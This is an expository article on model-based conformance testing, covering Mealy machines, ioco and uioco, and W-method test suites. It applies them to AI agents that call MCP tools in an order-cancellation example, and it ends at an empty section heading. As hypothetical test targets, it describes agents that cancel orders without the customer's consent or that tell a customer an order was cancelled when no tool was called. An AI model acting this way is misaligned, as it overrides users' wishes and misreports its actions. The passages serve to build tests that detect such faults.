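# Model-based conformance testing of AI agents' tool and protocol interfaces, and the limits set by nondeterminism

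## Model-based testing and the parts of an AI agent it can be applied to

Model-based testing checks software using tests that a program generates from a model, which is a formal description of how the software may behave. A test tool runs the generated test sequences, and the software passes if its responses agree with the model. Conformance testing checks whether a product keeps to a specification, such as a standard for a communication protocol. *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems* (Tretmans, 1996) describes the aim as increasing confidence that an implementation works as its specification prescribes.

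Model-based testing is usually applied to protocols, embedded controllers and other systems that respond to events. An AI agent is also such a system. It consists of a language model (a neural network that generates text) and the prompts, tools and control code that let it act. Most of this is ordinary software, which the method can test with little change. The language model's own choices are harder to test, so a tester has to be clear about which part of the agent a test covers.

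### The testing loop

The running software is the system under test. The tester treats it as a black box, learning about it only by sending inputs and watching outputs. *Tester versus Bug* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2018) describes a test case as a finite scenario that the generator builds step by step. At each step, the generator either picks an input that the model allows in the current state or waits for an output and compares it with what the model permits. A forbidden output ends the test with the verdict *fail*. If the tester stops before seeing one, the verdict is *pass*.

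An adapter connects the tests to the system, because a model uses abstract events such as "cancel" while real software exchanges bytes. In *TorX*, Tretmans and Brinksma (2003) describe the adapter in the test tool of the same name, which came out of a Dutch research project that ran from 1998 to 2002 and included Philips and Lucent. The adapter encodes each abstract action into the concrete message the system expects, decodes the reply, and converts a time-out into the abstract event "no output". It depends on both the model and the system under test, so a new system usually needs a new adapter. A mistake in the adapter can cause correct software to fail a test.

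In traditional test automation, people wrote scripts and a computer ran them. TorX also automates the writing, generating each test as it runs. At each step, it computes which inputs and outputs the model allows, then chooses between sending an input and observing an output. The choice is random unless the user supplies weights. TorX logs every step in both abstract and concrete form so that an engineer can replay a failing run.

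Conformance is a mathematical relation, but a running program isn't a mathematical object. Tretmans therefore assumes that every implementation has a formal model, which the tester doesn't know but can reason about. The loop depends on this assumption, which the literature calls the test hypothesis. It is easy to accept for a protocol library, but less so for an agent whose replies vary at random from run to run.

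Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, trace the theory to Edward Moore's 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments" (thought experiments) with abstract machines, which posed the problem of telling from outside whether a black box matches its design. Hennie gave a partial answer in 1964, with test sequences that were manageable for some machines but exponentially long in general. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, applied the approach to software, but only to control structures that a finite-state machine can represent. Interest then lapsed until the late 1980s, when communication protocols gave the problem a practical use. Tretmans's 1996 paper reworked the theory for systems with distinct inputs and outputs. TorX is based on ioco, a conformance relation from that line of work, which concerns the outputs a system may produce after any behaviour the model specifies.

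### A cancellation service as a Mealy machine

The simplest models in this tradition are Mealy machines, finite-state machines that give one output for each input. Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, define such a machine as a tuple $(Q, q_0, \delta, \lambda)$. $Q$ is a finite set of states, $q_0$ is the initial state, $\delta$ maps a state and an input to the next state, and $\lambda$ maps a state and an input to an output.

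For example, a shop's service for opening and cancelling an order accepts three inputs, *open*, *cancel* and *confirm*, and has three states: N (no order open), O (order open) and P (cancellation pending). It starts in N. Each cell below gives the output and then the next state.

| State | open | cancel | confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, no order open | ok, go to O | error, stay in N | error, stay in N |
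| O, order open | ok, stay in O | ask, go to P | error, stay in O |
| P, cancellation pending | ok, go to O | ask, stay in P | done, go to N |

The output *ask* is the service's request for confirmation, and *done* reports that the order is gone.

For a Mealy machine, a test is a sequence of inputs, and an implementation passes if it produces the same sequence of outputs as the model. The obvious test is *open, cancel, confirm*, which should give *ok, ask, done*. A more useful test is *open, cancel, open, confirm*. The second *open* withdraws the pending cancellation, so the model's outputs are *ok, ask, ok, error*. If a programmer forgot to clear the "pending" flag at that point, the service would always pass the first test, but in the second it would return *done* at the last step and delete an order that the customer had decided to keep.

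### Agents, tool calls and MCP

A language model only generates text, so it cannot directly reach the shop's database. It can, however, generate a tool call, which is a structured request, with a tool's name and arguments, that other software carries out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to such tools. According to its July 2026 release announcement, its main software development kits (SDKs, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers) were downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

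Model Context Protocol's specification page *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application around the language model. It holds the conversation, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. It also creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server offers tools, such as the three operations of the cancellation service.

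The traffic starts with discovery. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests a list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each one with its name, a description in plain language and an input schema. The schema is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool expects and their types. For a tool named `cancel_order` it might require one string, `order_id`. If the language model then selects that tool, the client sends the server a message like this one, leaving out some fields about the protocol version and the client:

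```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A17" }
  }
}
```

The reply carries the same `id` and a result, such as a line of text requesting confirmation for order A17. The client passes the result back to the language model, which generates the next step.

An input schema is also a formal description, but a much weaker one than the state machine. It specifies the form of a single call but does not constrain the order of calls. A `confirm_order` call with a well-formed order number satisfies the schema in all three states. Only the table shows that the call should succeed in P and fail in N and O.

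The order number also links one call to the next. The Model Context Protocol no longer has sessions at the protocol level, so a server can't rely on the connection to do this. The protocol's guidance is to store such state under an explicit identifier, which the language model supplies again in each later call. The table therefore describes the life of one order number. The adapter fills in that number during a test, but the language model does so in live use. If the model copies the number wrongly, even a server that conforms perfectly may start cancelling a different order.

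The adapter also needs to distinguish between MCP's two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover malformed requests and calls to tools that do not exist. Tool execution errors cover failures such as violations of business rules, and come back inside an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The *error* in the table is a tool execution error. If the adapter translated both kinds into *error*, and the developer had misspelled `confirm_order` when registering the tool, the test that sends *confirm* in state N would pass even though the server has no tool by that name.

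### Three systems under test

An agent that uses the cancellation service contains at least three things a tester could mean by "the system".

The first is the protocol software that receives the agent's tool calls, meaning the SDK or the tool server built on it. The tester takes the agent's place and sends whatever calls the test requires, including ones that no sensible agent would send. The Mealy machine applies without modification. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, test the SDK separately because if it fails to enforce a constraint, clients and servers built on it will too, unless their developers add a check. They also point out that testing a deployed server from outside cannot show whether a fault lies in the SDK or in the server's own code. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, similarly limited their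 study to servers. They classified 833 confirmed fault reports from GitHub projects, excluding faults that belonged only to clients, host applications or the logic that steers an agent.

The second system is the framework code in the host, which carries results to the language model. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the host routes a tool call through the right client and may add the returned content to the language model's context, the text from which it generates its next output. Faults in this code can go unnoticed. If the framework drops the `isError` flag and leaves only an unhelpful message, the language model's reply to the customer may wrongly state that the cancellation went through. A tester can check the code against the specification, under which clients *should* pass tool execution errors to the language model and *may* pass on protocol errors. For the test, an engineer can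 replace the language model with a stub, a small program that returns scripted replies, and put a fake server at the other end. This removes the language model's randomness and leaves ordinary software with two interfaces.

The third part is the agent's choice of what to call and what to tell the user. Here the inputs and outputs are reversed. Tretmans defines outputs as actions that the system initiates and controls, and inputs as actions that its environment controls, so one party's inputs are the other's outputs. *Confirm* is therefore an input to the server and an output of the agent, and *ask* is the reverse.

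| System under test | What the tester sends | What the tester observes |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol library or tool server | Tool calls | Results and errors |
| Framework code | Scripted choices in place of the language model; results in place of the server | Messages to the server; text for the language model's context |
| The agent's choices | User messages; tool results | Tool calls; replies to the user |

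This matters because a tester controls only inputs. Someone testing the server can send *confirm* in state N as often as they like and check for *error* each time. To test the agent, which sends *confirm* itself, they can play the customer and the service. They return *ask* when the agent calls *cancel*, have the customer write "actually, leave it", and watch whether the agent sends *confirm*.

The model of an agent also takes a different form. The server has three abstract inputs, whereas the agent's inputs include anything a customer might type. A Mealy machine gives exactly one output per input, but an agent may respond to one message with two tool calls and a sentence of explanation, or with no tool call.

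The agent in the example must follow a single rule: it may call *confirm* only after the user has said yes to a stated cancellation. The state table does not express this rule. The sequence *open, cancel, confirm* with the outputs *ok, ask, done* is correct behaviour for the server whether the customer agreed, refused or never saw the question. The server could not detect the difference from the calls alone, because MCP is designed to keep the full conversation with the host and give servers only the context they need. A service could therefore pass a perfect test suite even if the agent calling it cancels orders against customers' wishes.

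Where the rule is enforced is partly a design decision, though. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients prompt the user for confirmation on sensitive operations. If the host does this with a dialog box that blocks the call until the user clicks, the check is in framework code, where an engineer can test it with a stub. The July 2026 revision also lets a server respond to a call with a request for further input, after which the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way for tools to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. If a shop built its cancellations this way, and the client actually put the question to a person, the shop would no longer rely on the language model to judge from the chat whether the customer had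 agreed. The language model would still choose which order to cancel and what to tell the customer about it.

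## What it means for a system to conform to a model

A test tool needs an exact rule for when a response counts as wrong. For Mealy machines the rule is equivalence, which means that the system gives the same outputs as the model for every sequence of inputs. The output function $\lambda$ covers only one input at a time, so the definition first extends it to sequences. Write $\varepsilon$ for the empty sequence, $a$ for an input and $w$ for the inputs that follow it:

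$$\lambda^*(q,\varepsilon)=\varepsilon,\qquad \lambda^*(q,aw)=\lambda(q,a)\,\lambda^*(\delta(q,a),w)$$

Two machines $M$ and $S$ are equivalent if $\lambda_M^*(q_0^M,w)=\lambda_S^*(q_0^S,w)$ for every finite input sequence $w$. Their states don't have to match, so a cancellation service with thousands of internal states is equivalent to the three-state table if its outputs always match the table's. The service whose programmer forgot to clear the "pending" flag isn't equivalent, because after *open, cancel, open, confirm* its last output is *done* instead of *error*.

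This works as long as there is only one right answer. Suppose the shop lets a busy service answer *cancel* with *wait* instead of *ask*, leaving the order open. A function can't return both, so the modeller might have $\lambda$ return the set {*ask*, *wait*} and require the system to have the same set. But equivalence would then fail a service that always has enough capacity, because it never returns *wait*, even though the shop meant that answer to be optional.

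This problem arises at almost every step an agent takes. After "cancel my order", one good agent may ask the customer which order they mean, while another looks up the order first. The conformance relation ioco (input-output conformance) handles such cases by requiring the system's possible outputs to be a subset of those the model permits. It goes back to Tretmans's *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs and Repetitive Quiescence* (1996).

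### Transition systems, traces and silence

Bonifacio and Moura (2019), in *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems*, argue that Mealy machines limit what designers can model because they tie every output to an input. A Mealy machine has no natural way to represent, for example, a service that sends an unprompted notice when a pending cancellation expires. Other kinds of model treat accepting an input, producing an output and carrying out an internal computation as separate actions (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019).

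Labelled transition systems are models of this kind. *Matching Implementations to Specifications* (Janssen and Tretmans, 2019) defines one as a tuple $(Q, A_I, A_U, T, q_0)$ of states, inputs, outputs, transitions and an initial state. Each transition leads from one state to another and is labelled with an input, an output or $\tau$, which marks an internal step that the tester can't see. If several outputs are possible in the same state, the system may produce any of them.

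The table below is a small model of this kind for the shop's agent. It assumes the agent also has a tool for looking up order details. It leaves out the *cancel* call, which deletes nothing by itself. When the agent makes that call, the adapter returns the service's *ask* and records neither event. The inputs are the customer's messages (*request*, *yes*, *no*) and the results of tool calls (*details*, *done*). The outputs are two tool calls (*lookup*, *confirm*) and two kinds of message to the customer. A *question* asks whether to cancel a particular order, and a *reply* tells the customer the current situation.

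| State | Inputs the model specifies | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, idle | *request*, go to 1 | silence |
| 1, request received | none | *question*, go to 2; *lookup*, go to 3 |
| 2, waiting for the customer | *yes*, go to 4; *no*, go to 6 | silence |
| 3, waiting for order details | *details*, go to 1 | silence |
| 4, customer agreed | none | *confirm*, go to 5; *question*, go to 2 |
| 5, waiting for the service | *done*, go to 6 | silence |
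| 6, reply due | none | *reply*, go to 0 |

The model now includes the shop's rule that the agent may confirm only after a yes, because *confirm* appears only in state 4 and only *yes* leads there.

A trace is a sequence of inputs and outputs that a system can show from its initial state, such as *request, question, yes, confirm*. A conformance relation that only required every trace of the agent to be a trace of the model would be too strict about inputs and too lax about outputs. Every real agent would fail it, because a customer can send *request* twice in a row, which the table doesn't cover. It also wouldn't detect an agent's failure to respond to a request, because the resulting trace is just *request*, which is in the model.

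Tretmans illustrates a related weakness with a candy machine. After inserting a shilling, the customer should be able to choose between liquorice and chocolate. A second machine selects one of the two internally and makes only that one available. Both machines have the same traces, but a customer who wants chocolate from the second may get stuck. To detect this difference, a tester must be able to record that the machine did not respond.

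In ioco, the absence of output is therefore an observation, called quiescence. A state is quiescent if the system can't produce an output or take an internal step there, so it remains in that state until the next input. Quiescence is usually written $\delta$, which is unrelated to the transition function of a Mealy machine. The theory adds a transition labelled $\delta$ from each quiescent state back to itself. The states marked "silence" in the table have such a loop. Traces that may include $\delta$ are called suspension traces, and $Straces(s)$ is the set of suspension traces of the model $s$. One of them is *request, question, $\delta$, yes, confirm*, in which the tester checks that the agent waits for the customer before answering on the customer's behalf.

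The time-out after which the adapter reports quiescence is hard to choose when the agent uses a language model. If the time-out is 30 seconds and the agent sometimes takes 40, the adapter will report silence when the agent is only slow, and a correct agent will fail the test. A longer time-out avoids this, but the tester must then wait for all of it whenever the correct behaviour is silence.

### The definition of ioco

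After a trace $\sigma$, a system may be in any of several states, because it can take internal steps or because the same label can lead to different states. The set of these states is $s \text{ after } \sigma$. The set $out(s \text{ after } \sigma)$ contains every output possible in at least one of them, and it includes $\delta$ if at least one is quiescent.

The theory also assumes that the system under test is input-enabled, meaning it accepts every input in every state. This assumption fits agents, since a customer can type anything at any time, and tool servers that answer every call, even if only with an error. The model doesn't have to be input-enabled, so the modeller can leave inputs out.

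With $i$ for the system under test and $s$ for the model, the definition is:

$$i\ \mathbf{ioco}\ s \iff \text{for every } \sigma\in Straces(s):\ out(i \text{ after } \sigma)\subseteq out(s \text{ after } \sigma)$$

After any behaviour that the model specifies, a conforming system produces only outputs that the model permits and is silent only where the model permits silence. If the system never shows some trace $\sigma$, the set on the left is empty and the condition holds automatically. An agent that never looks up orders therefore meets every requirement about what should follow a *lookup*.

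For the original three-state service, ioco and equivalence agree as long as the tester waits for each reply before sending the next call. The model then permits exactly one output after each input. Silence counts as an output, so the system's set of outputs is never empty and can be a subset of the model's one-element set only if the two are equal.

The model of the agent leaves more room. After *request*, it is in state 1, so the permitted set is {*question*, *lookup*}.

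| What the agent does after *request* | Its possible outputs | Within the permitted set? |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks the customer | {*question*} | yes |
| Always looks up the order | {*lookup*} | yes |
| Picks one of these two at random | {*question*, *lookup*} | yes |
| Confirms at once | {*confirm*} | no |
| Usually asks, but confirms at once in one conversation out of a thousand | {*question*, *confirm*} | no |
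| Stays silent | {$\delta$} | no |

A single "no" shows that the agent does not conform, but a "yes" covers only this trace, and the agent must still meet the condition after every other trace of the model. An agent that tells the customer "your order is cancelled" without calling any tool also fails here, provided the adapter recognises the message as a *reply* rather than a *question*.

### What a conforming agent can still do

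An agent whose behavior varies randomly can still conform to a model. Two agents may choose at random between *question* and *lookup*, one asking in 99% of conversations and the other in 1%. They have the same set of possible outputs, so both conform to the same models under ioco. If the shop cares about the proportions, it needs a relation such as the one that *ioco theory for probabilistic automata* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2015) defines for models with probabilities.

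The model permits a second *question* in state 4 so that the agent can double-check an unclear answer. An agent that responded to every *yes* with another question would therefore conform, even though the customer would never get the order cancelled. An agent that looked up the same order over and over would also conform.

Luthmann, Mennicke and Lochau (2016), in *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing*, attribute the problem to a limit on what ioco can express. Where a model permits several outputs but not silence, a conforming system must be able to produce at least one of them and must produce no output outside that set. The modeller cannot make a particular output obligatory. Removing *question* from state 4 would rule out the endless questioner, but it would also fail an agent that double-checks a reply such as "yes, I suppose, unless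 it's already shipped". The modeller could instead add states to count the questions and permit only two.

Luthmann and colleagues propose a model with separate transitions for what a system *must* and *may* be able to do. If *confirm* were a *must* in state 4, an agent that never confirms would no longer conform. This makes the model more precise but testing harder. A tester who has seen twenty runs without a *confirm* can't conclude that the agent would never send one, unless they make a fairness assumption, namely that enough runs will show every possible response.

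A more dangerous gap is that ioco doesn't constrain how the agent responds to inputs the model doesn't mention. Suppose the agent has asked whether to cancel order A17, and the customer writes "can you change my delivery address?" State 2 specifies only *yes* and *no*. A trace with this message is therefore not in $Straces(s)$, and ioco places no condition on what follows. The agent could respond by calling *confirm* and still conform. Generated tests won't expose this either because, as Luthmann and colleagues put it, ioco supports only positive testing, in which the tester never tries unspecified inputs.

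Leaving inputs out is often sensible, because it lets a team begin with a partial model, and a tool supplier may have no duty to handle calls outside the agreed interface. But a model this small will omit most of what a customer could type to an agent that reads free text. The modeller can add a catch-all input, *other*, for every message that is neither a *yes* nor a *no*. Angelic completion, a standard repair, adds each missing input as a loop back to the same state. This would be wrong in state 2, which is quiescent, because the agent would have to ignore the question about the address. A better model sends *other* to a new state that permits a *reply* or a *question* but not *confirm*, and then returns to state 2.

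### Models with hidden choices

Janssen and Tretmans show that a common explanation in papers on ioco, that a system is free to do anything after an unspecified input, is inaccurate when the model contains choices that the tester can't see.

One of their abstract examples can be adapted to the shop. Suppose an agent may or may not open the chat with a greeting, and the model represents this as an internal choice between two branches. In the greeting branch, if the customer's *request* arrives first, the greeting must still follow. In the other branch, the agent stays silent, and the modeller has forgotten to specify *request*.

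Suppose an agent never greets and never responds to the request. If the tester waits before sending *request*, the observed silence shows that the model is in the second branch, where *request* is unspecified, so the agent's continued silence seems acceptable. If the tester sends *request* immediately, only the greeting branch specifies that trace, and silence is forbidden. The agent fails to conform because of this second trace, but a tester who always waits first will never see a *fail*.

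Such dependencies between traces can make it impossible for any system to conform to a model. Janssen and Tretmans discuss a model, first described by Bourdonov and Kossatchev, that requires one output if the tester pauses only before the first of two inputs and a different output if the tester pauses only between them. Observing a silence doesn't change the system's state, so a system could also do after either pause alone whatever it could do after both, but no output is acceptable in both single-pause cases.

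*Goodbye ioco, hello uioco* (Tretmans, 2019), written by the relation's inventor, lists these among ioco's "weird and unpleasant properties". Another is that a model might not conform to itself, because ioco requires a system to accept every input, which a model need not do. Engineers also can't use ioco directly to check that a more detailed model refines a simpler one.

Tretmans prefers a variant, uioco, which constrains the system after a trace only if the model specifies each input along the way in *every* state it could be in when that input occurs. In the greeting example, one of the possible states doesn't specify *request*, so the silent agent conforms under uioco. Uioco is weaker than ioco, but it guarantees that every model has at least one conforming system. It is also more practical for testing, because under mild conditions an algorithm can decide whether any uioco-conforming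 system could have produced a given trace. Janssen and Tretmans prove that the same question is undecidable in general for ioco, and they suggest making uioco the standard relation. For the agent model in the table, the two relations coincide because each trace leads to a single state.

### Generating tests from the model

In Tretmans's test-generation algorithm, the tester repeatedly chooses to stop, send an input or observe. The algorithm tracks $K$, the set of states the model could be in after the events so far. The tester may send any input the model specifies in at least one state of $K$. An observation outside $out(K)$ ends the test with *fail*, even if it is an output that arrives just before the tester can send a planned input. After any other event, the algorithm updates $K$ and continues.

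The algorithm leaves the choices open, and different choices produce different tests. Every test must eventually stop. Since the tester can't know in advance which output will come, a test is a tree with a branch for each possible observation.

One such test checks how the agent responds when the customer backs out. The tester sends *request* and observes. If the agent sends *question*, the tester answers *no* and observes again. A *reply* then leads to *pass*, and anything else, including *confirm* or silence, leads to *fail*. If the agent sends *lookup* instead, the tester returns *details* and stops with *pass*. Any other observation after *request* leads to *fail*. An agent that looks up the order first can therefore pass without being tested on *no*. To test that case, the tester has to repeat the test until the agent asks, or extend the *lookup* branch to continue to the question.

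Timing can also determine which behaviour a test reaches. Suppose the modeller adds *no* to state 4, because a customer might change their mind just after saying yes. The agent may be about to call *confirm* when the tester wants to send *no*. van den Bos and Stoelinga distinguish four assumptions about such conflicts:

- The tester can always get the input in first.
- The system always produces its output first.
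- Either may happen, with no guarantee. This is close to the assumption in the original ioco theory.
- Either may happen, but the tester will succeed after finitely many attempts.

Which one fits an agent depends largely on the host. If the host holds new messages until the agent finishes its turn, the agent always completes its outputs before it receives the next input, and no test can show how it would handle a request that changes mid-turn.

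### Soundness and exhaustiveness

A test suite is sound if every conforming system passes it, and exhaustive if every system that passes it conforms. Tretmans calls a suite with both properties complete:

$$T \text{ is complete} \iff \text{for every } i:\ (i\ \mathbf{ioco}\ s \iff i \text{ passes } T)$$

Soundness and exhaustiveness are each trivial to achieve alone. An empty test suite is sound because no system can fail it, and a suite that fails every system is exhaustive because it fails all the nonconforming ones.

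The algorithm's tests are sound because they give the verdict *fail* only when a system follows a trace $\sigma$ in $Straces(s)$ with an observation that is not in $out(s \text{ after } \sigma)$, which violates the definition of ioco. This assumes that the adapter translates every event correctly and that a time-out really means silence.

The set of all tests that the algorithm can generate is also exhaustive. If a system doesn't conform, there is some trace $\sigma$ of the model after which the system can produce a forbidden output $x$. The algorithm can generate a test that follows $\sigma$, sending its inputs and observing its outputs in order, and then makes one more observation. At least one possible run of that test shows $x$ and ends in *fail*.

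This set is usually infinite. The agent model has loops, so its traces have no maximum length. If the longest test in a finite suite has 100 events, an agent could follow the model for the first 100 events of every conversation and then call *confirm* without asking. It would pass the suite and still not conform, and the same argument works for any other length. Such a fault is plausible in an agent because a language model can lose track of an instruction from the start of a long conversation.

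Tretmans therefore settles for sound suites in practice, which can find faults but can't prove that there are none. To get a finite suite that is also exhaustive, a tester has to restrict the systems considered to a fault domain. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (Simão and Petrenko, 2014) does this under certain assumptions about the model and the system.

Even a finite test suite may, in theory, require infinitely many runs. In Tretmans's definition, a system passes a test only if every possible run of the test ends in *pass*. One run is enough for a deterministic service that takes turns with the tester, but a nondeterministic system may take a different branch each time, so the tester has to repeat the test. ioco's definition of correctness allows nondeterminism, but it doesn't give a number of runs after which the tester can safely stop.

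The earlier agent, which confirms at once in one conversation out of a thousand, doesn't conform. A very short test that sends *request* and then observes can expose it. But if the conversations are independent, there is about a 90% chance ($0.999^{100}$) that a hundred runs of that test will all end in *pass*.

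## Deriving a finite test suite and measuring its adequacy

Even in a deterministic system, a finite test suite can miss any fault that needs more inputs to trigger than its longest test contains. Suppose the developer of the cancellation service adds a counter for repeated calls, and by mistake the fourth *cancel* in a row deletes the order without a *confirm*. The shortest test that exposes this fault has five inputs: *open*, then *cancel* four times.

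In *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites*, Bonifacio and Moura (2015) calculate how many states an implementation can have before a test suite for a finite-state machine stops being complete. They derive this limit from the size of the suite and the number of states in the model. For ioco, Bonifacio and Moura (2019) prove that even some one-state models have no finite complete suite.

A tester who wants a guarantee therefore has to choose a fault domain, which is a set of systems within which the suite must detect every faulty one. For Mealy machines, the usual fault domain contains all machines with at most $m$ states. A suite is $m$-complete if it detects every faulty machine in this domain.

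### The W-method

As Vaandrager and Melse recount, Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a general way to build $m$-complete suites in the 1970s. Their W-method needs a deterministic model that specifies every input in every state and has no two states with the same behaviour. The three-state table meets these conditions.

The first ingredient is a state cover $A$, a set of input sequences that between them reach every state of the model. For the service, the empty sequence leads to N, *open* leads to O, and *open, cancel* leads to P:

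$$A=\{\varepsilon,\ \text{open},\ \text{open}\cdot\text{cancel}\}$$

The other ingredient is a characterising set $W$. For any two states of the model, it contains at least one input sequence to which they respond differently. The set {*cancel*, *confirm*} is enough here:

| State | Response to *cancel* | Response to *confirm* |
|---|---|---|
| N, no order open | error | error |
| O, order open | ask | error |
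| P, cancellation pending | ask | done |

If the tester assumes that the service has no more states than the model, the suite is

$$T=A\cdot I^{\le 1}\cdot W$$

where $I$ is the set of three inputs and $I^{\le 1}$ contains every input sequence of length zero or one. The dots mean that each test joins one sequence from each set. A test therefore brings the service to a known state, may send one more input, and then sends *cancel* or *confirm* to check where the service has ended up. Every test must start in N, which the adapter can arrange by using a new order number each time.

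Joining $A$ and $I^{\le 1}$ gives ten different sequences, and adding the two possible endings makes 20. Six of these are the beginnings of longer ones, so the tester doesn't need to run them separately. The other 14 contain 44 inputs in total:

| Transition under test | Inputs before the final check | Final input |
|---|---|---|
| *cancel* in N | *cancel* | *cancel* or *confirm* |
| *confirm* in N | *confirm* | *cancel* or *confirm* |
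| *open* in O | *open, open* | *cancel* or *confirm* |
| *confirm* in O | *open, confirm* | *cancel* or *confirm* |
| *open* in P | *open, cancel, open* | *cancel* or *confirm* |
| *cancel* in P | *open, cancel, cancel* | *cancel* or *confirm* |
| *confirm* in P | *open, cancel, confirm* | *cancel* or *confirm* |

The tests for the other transitions also exercise the remaining two, *open* in N and *cancel* in O. The suite also contains *open, cancel, open, confirm*, which exposes the forgotten "pending" flag.

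Passing these tests proves the service correct, assuming it has at most three states. The service gives a different combination of responses to *cancel* and *confirm* after each of the three sequences in $A$, so it must have exactly three states, and the tester can use the responses to match each state to N, O or P. The longer tests then check all nine transitions. The output shows whether the service answered correctly, and the responses to the final inputs show whether it moved to the right state. If every transition has the right output and target, the service is equivalent to the model.

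This argument depends on determinism. To identify a state, the tester has to reach it twice, sending *cancel* the first time and *confirm* the second. If the same inputs could lead to different states, the two responses might not come from the same one.

### The cost of allowing extra states

The real service may have more states than the model. For example, after a completed cancellation it might enter a fourth state where it rejects every call, including *open*, instead of returning to N. A customer could then never reopen the order. This service passes all 14 tests because none of them sends *open* after *done*.

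To allow for $k$ extra states, so that $m=n+k$ for a model with $n$ states, the W-method uses longer sequences in the middle:

$$T=A\cdot I^{\le k+1}\cdot W$$

The reason is a lemma used in the proofs of *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021). If a set of sequences doesn't yet reach every state of a machine, extending the sequences by one input reaches at least one new state. So if the service has $k$ states beyond the three that $A$ reaches, $k$ more inputs are enough to reach them all. One further input tests the transitions that leave them.

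With $k=1$, the suite includes tests that begin *open, cancel, confirm, open* and so detects the service that refuses to reopen an order. But each of the 14 tests becomes three, because the tester has to try all three inputs at the new position. In general, the suite has $14\cdot 3^k$ tests.

The base of this exponential is the number of inputs. Suppose the shop adds 17 tools that only look things up and never change the state of an order. The same $A$ and $W$ still work, but each state now has 20 inputs to try. Of the 60 transitions, two lie inside the state cover, and the other 58 each need a final check with both inputs in $W$. That gives 116 tests for $k=0$, and $116\cdot 20^k$ in general.

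| Extra states $k$ | Tests with 3 inputs | Tests with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 116 |
| 1 | 42 | 2,320 |
| 2 | 126 | 46,400 |
| 3 | 378 | 928,000 |
| 4 | 1,134 | 18,560,000 |

At ten tests a second, the last suite in the right-hand column would take three weeks.

Four extra states is also not many. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each extra Boolean variable in a program can double the number of states. One hidden flag could turn the three-state service into a six-state one, for which the W-method needs 378 tests. Two flags could produce 12 states and require 275,562 tests, and three could produce 24 states and require about 146 billion. In 1964, Hennie called for a method that could cope with an appreciable increase in states.

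Two refinements of the W-method shrink the suite by using fewer inputs to identify a state. In the Wp-method, the check after a transition only has to distinguish the expected state from the others. *Cancel* is enough to identify N, because only N returns *error* for it, and *confirm* is enough to identify P, because only P returns *done* for it. Identifying O still takes both inputs. This reduces the suite from 14 tests to ten.

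The HSI-method (harmonised state identifiers) also requires the checks for any two states to share an input sequence that tells them apart. The checks for N and P, *cancel* and *confirm* respectively, share no input sequence, so the tester must also send *cancel* where the model expects P. This makes 11 tests. Both methods reduce the number of tests at each value of $k$, but that number still grows exponentially with $k$.

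### Measuring distance instead of counting states

Vaandrager and Melse's solution is to limit how far the system's states are from the state cover, rather than how many states it has. Their fault domain contains every machine whose states can all be reached by following a sequence in $A$ and then sending at most $k$ further inputs. This assumes that if a bug creates extra states, they can be reached within a few steps of a normal scenario.

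A *k-A-complete* suite detects every faulty machine in this domain. It also detects every machine, however large, in which two sequences from $A$ lead to equivalent states. For example, a service that ignored *cancel* would be in the same state after *open, cancel* as after *open*. Including these machines makes the new guarantee at least as strong as the old one. If $A$ contains one sequence for each of the model's $n$ states, every k-A-complete suite is also $m$-complete for $m=n+k$.

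For a state cover with $n$ sequences and a system with $l$ inputs, the machines in the distance-based domain can have up to

$$n+(nl-n+1)\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} l^j$$

states. With $n=3$, $l=3$ and $k=1$, this is ten: the three states that $A$ reaches, and one new state for each of the seven transitions that are not part of the cover. The 42-test suite is therefore complete for services with up to ten states, provided that every extra state is one input away from the cover. A guarantee for *all* ten-state services would need $k=7$ under the older approach, and 30,618 tests.

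The difference is greater for real protocols. Vaandrager and Melse use a model with 55 states and 13 inputs of the TCP server in the FreeBSD 10.2 operating system. For $k=2$, the usual guarantee covers implementations with up to 57 states, while the new domain contains machines with up to 9,309 states.

Vaandrager and Melse proved that suites from the Wp- and HSI-methods are already k-A-complete, so this stronger guarantee requires no new tests. The W-method is a special case of Wp. Suites from three later methods, H, SPY and SPYH, use fewer tests and are not always k-A-complete. One counterexample is a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, inserting a coin and pushing the bar. The SPYH-method produces five tests that detect every faulty turnstile with up to three states. A faulty turnstile with five states passes all five tests, even though each of its states is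 at most one input from the cover. The sequence *coin, push, coin, push* would have exposed the fault.

The H-method needs fewer tests partly because it requires fewer comparisons. If two sequences lead to different states in the model, the tester should check that they also do so in the implementation. The H-method requires this check only when one sequence continues the other, which is enough when the number of states is small. In their proof for k-A-completeness, Vaandrager and Melse also compare states on different paths. A tester can check an existing suite against their condition in time quadratic in the size of its test tree. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a suite that doesn't meet it may still be k-A-complete.

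The new domain is still an assumption about the system. Testers don't yet know how often real faulty implementations lie within it for small $k$, a question Vaandrager and Melse leave open. The service with the retry counter, which deletes an order at the fourth *cancel*, has a state two inputs beyond the cover. If the counter instead went wrong at the hundredth *cancel*, the distance would be 98, and no practical value of $k$ would put the service in the domain.

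### Finite suites for ioco

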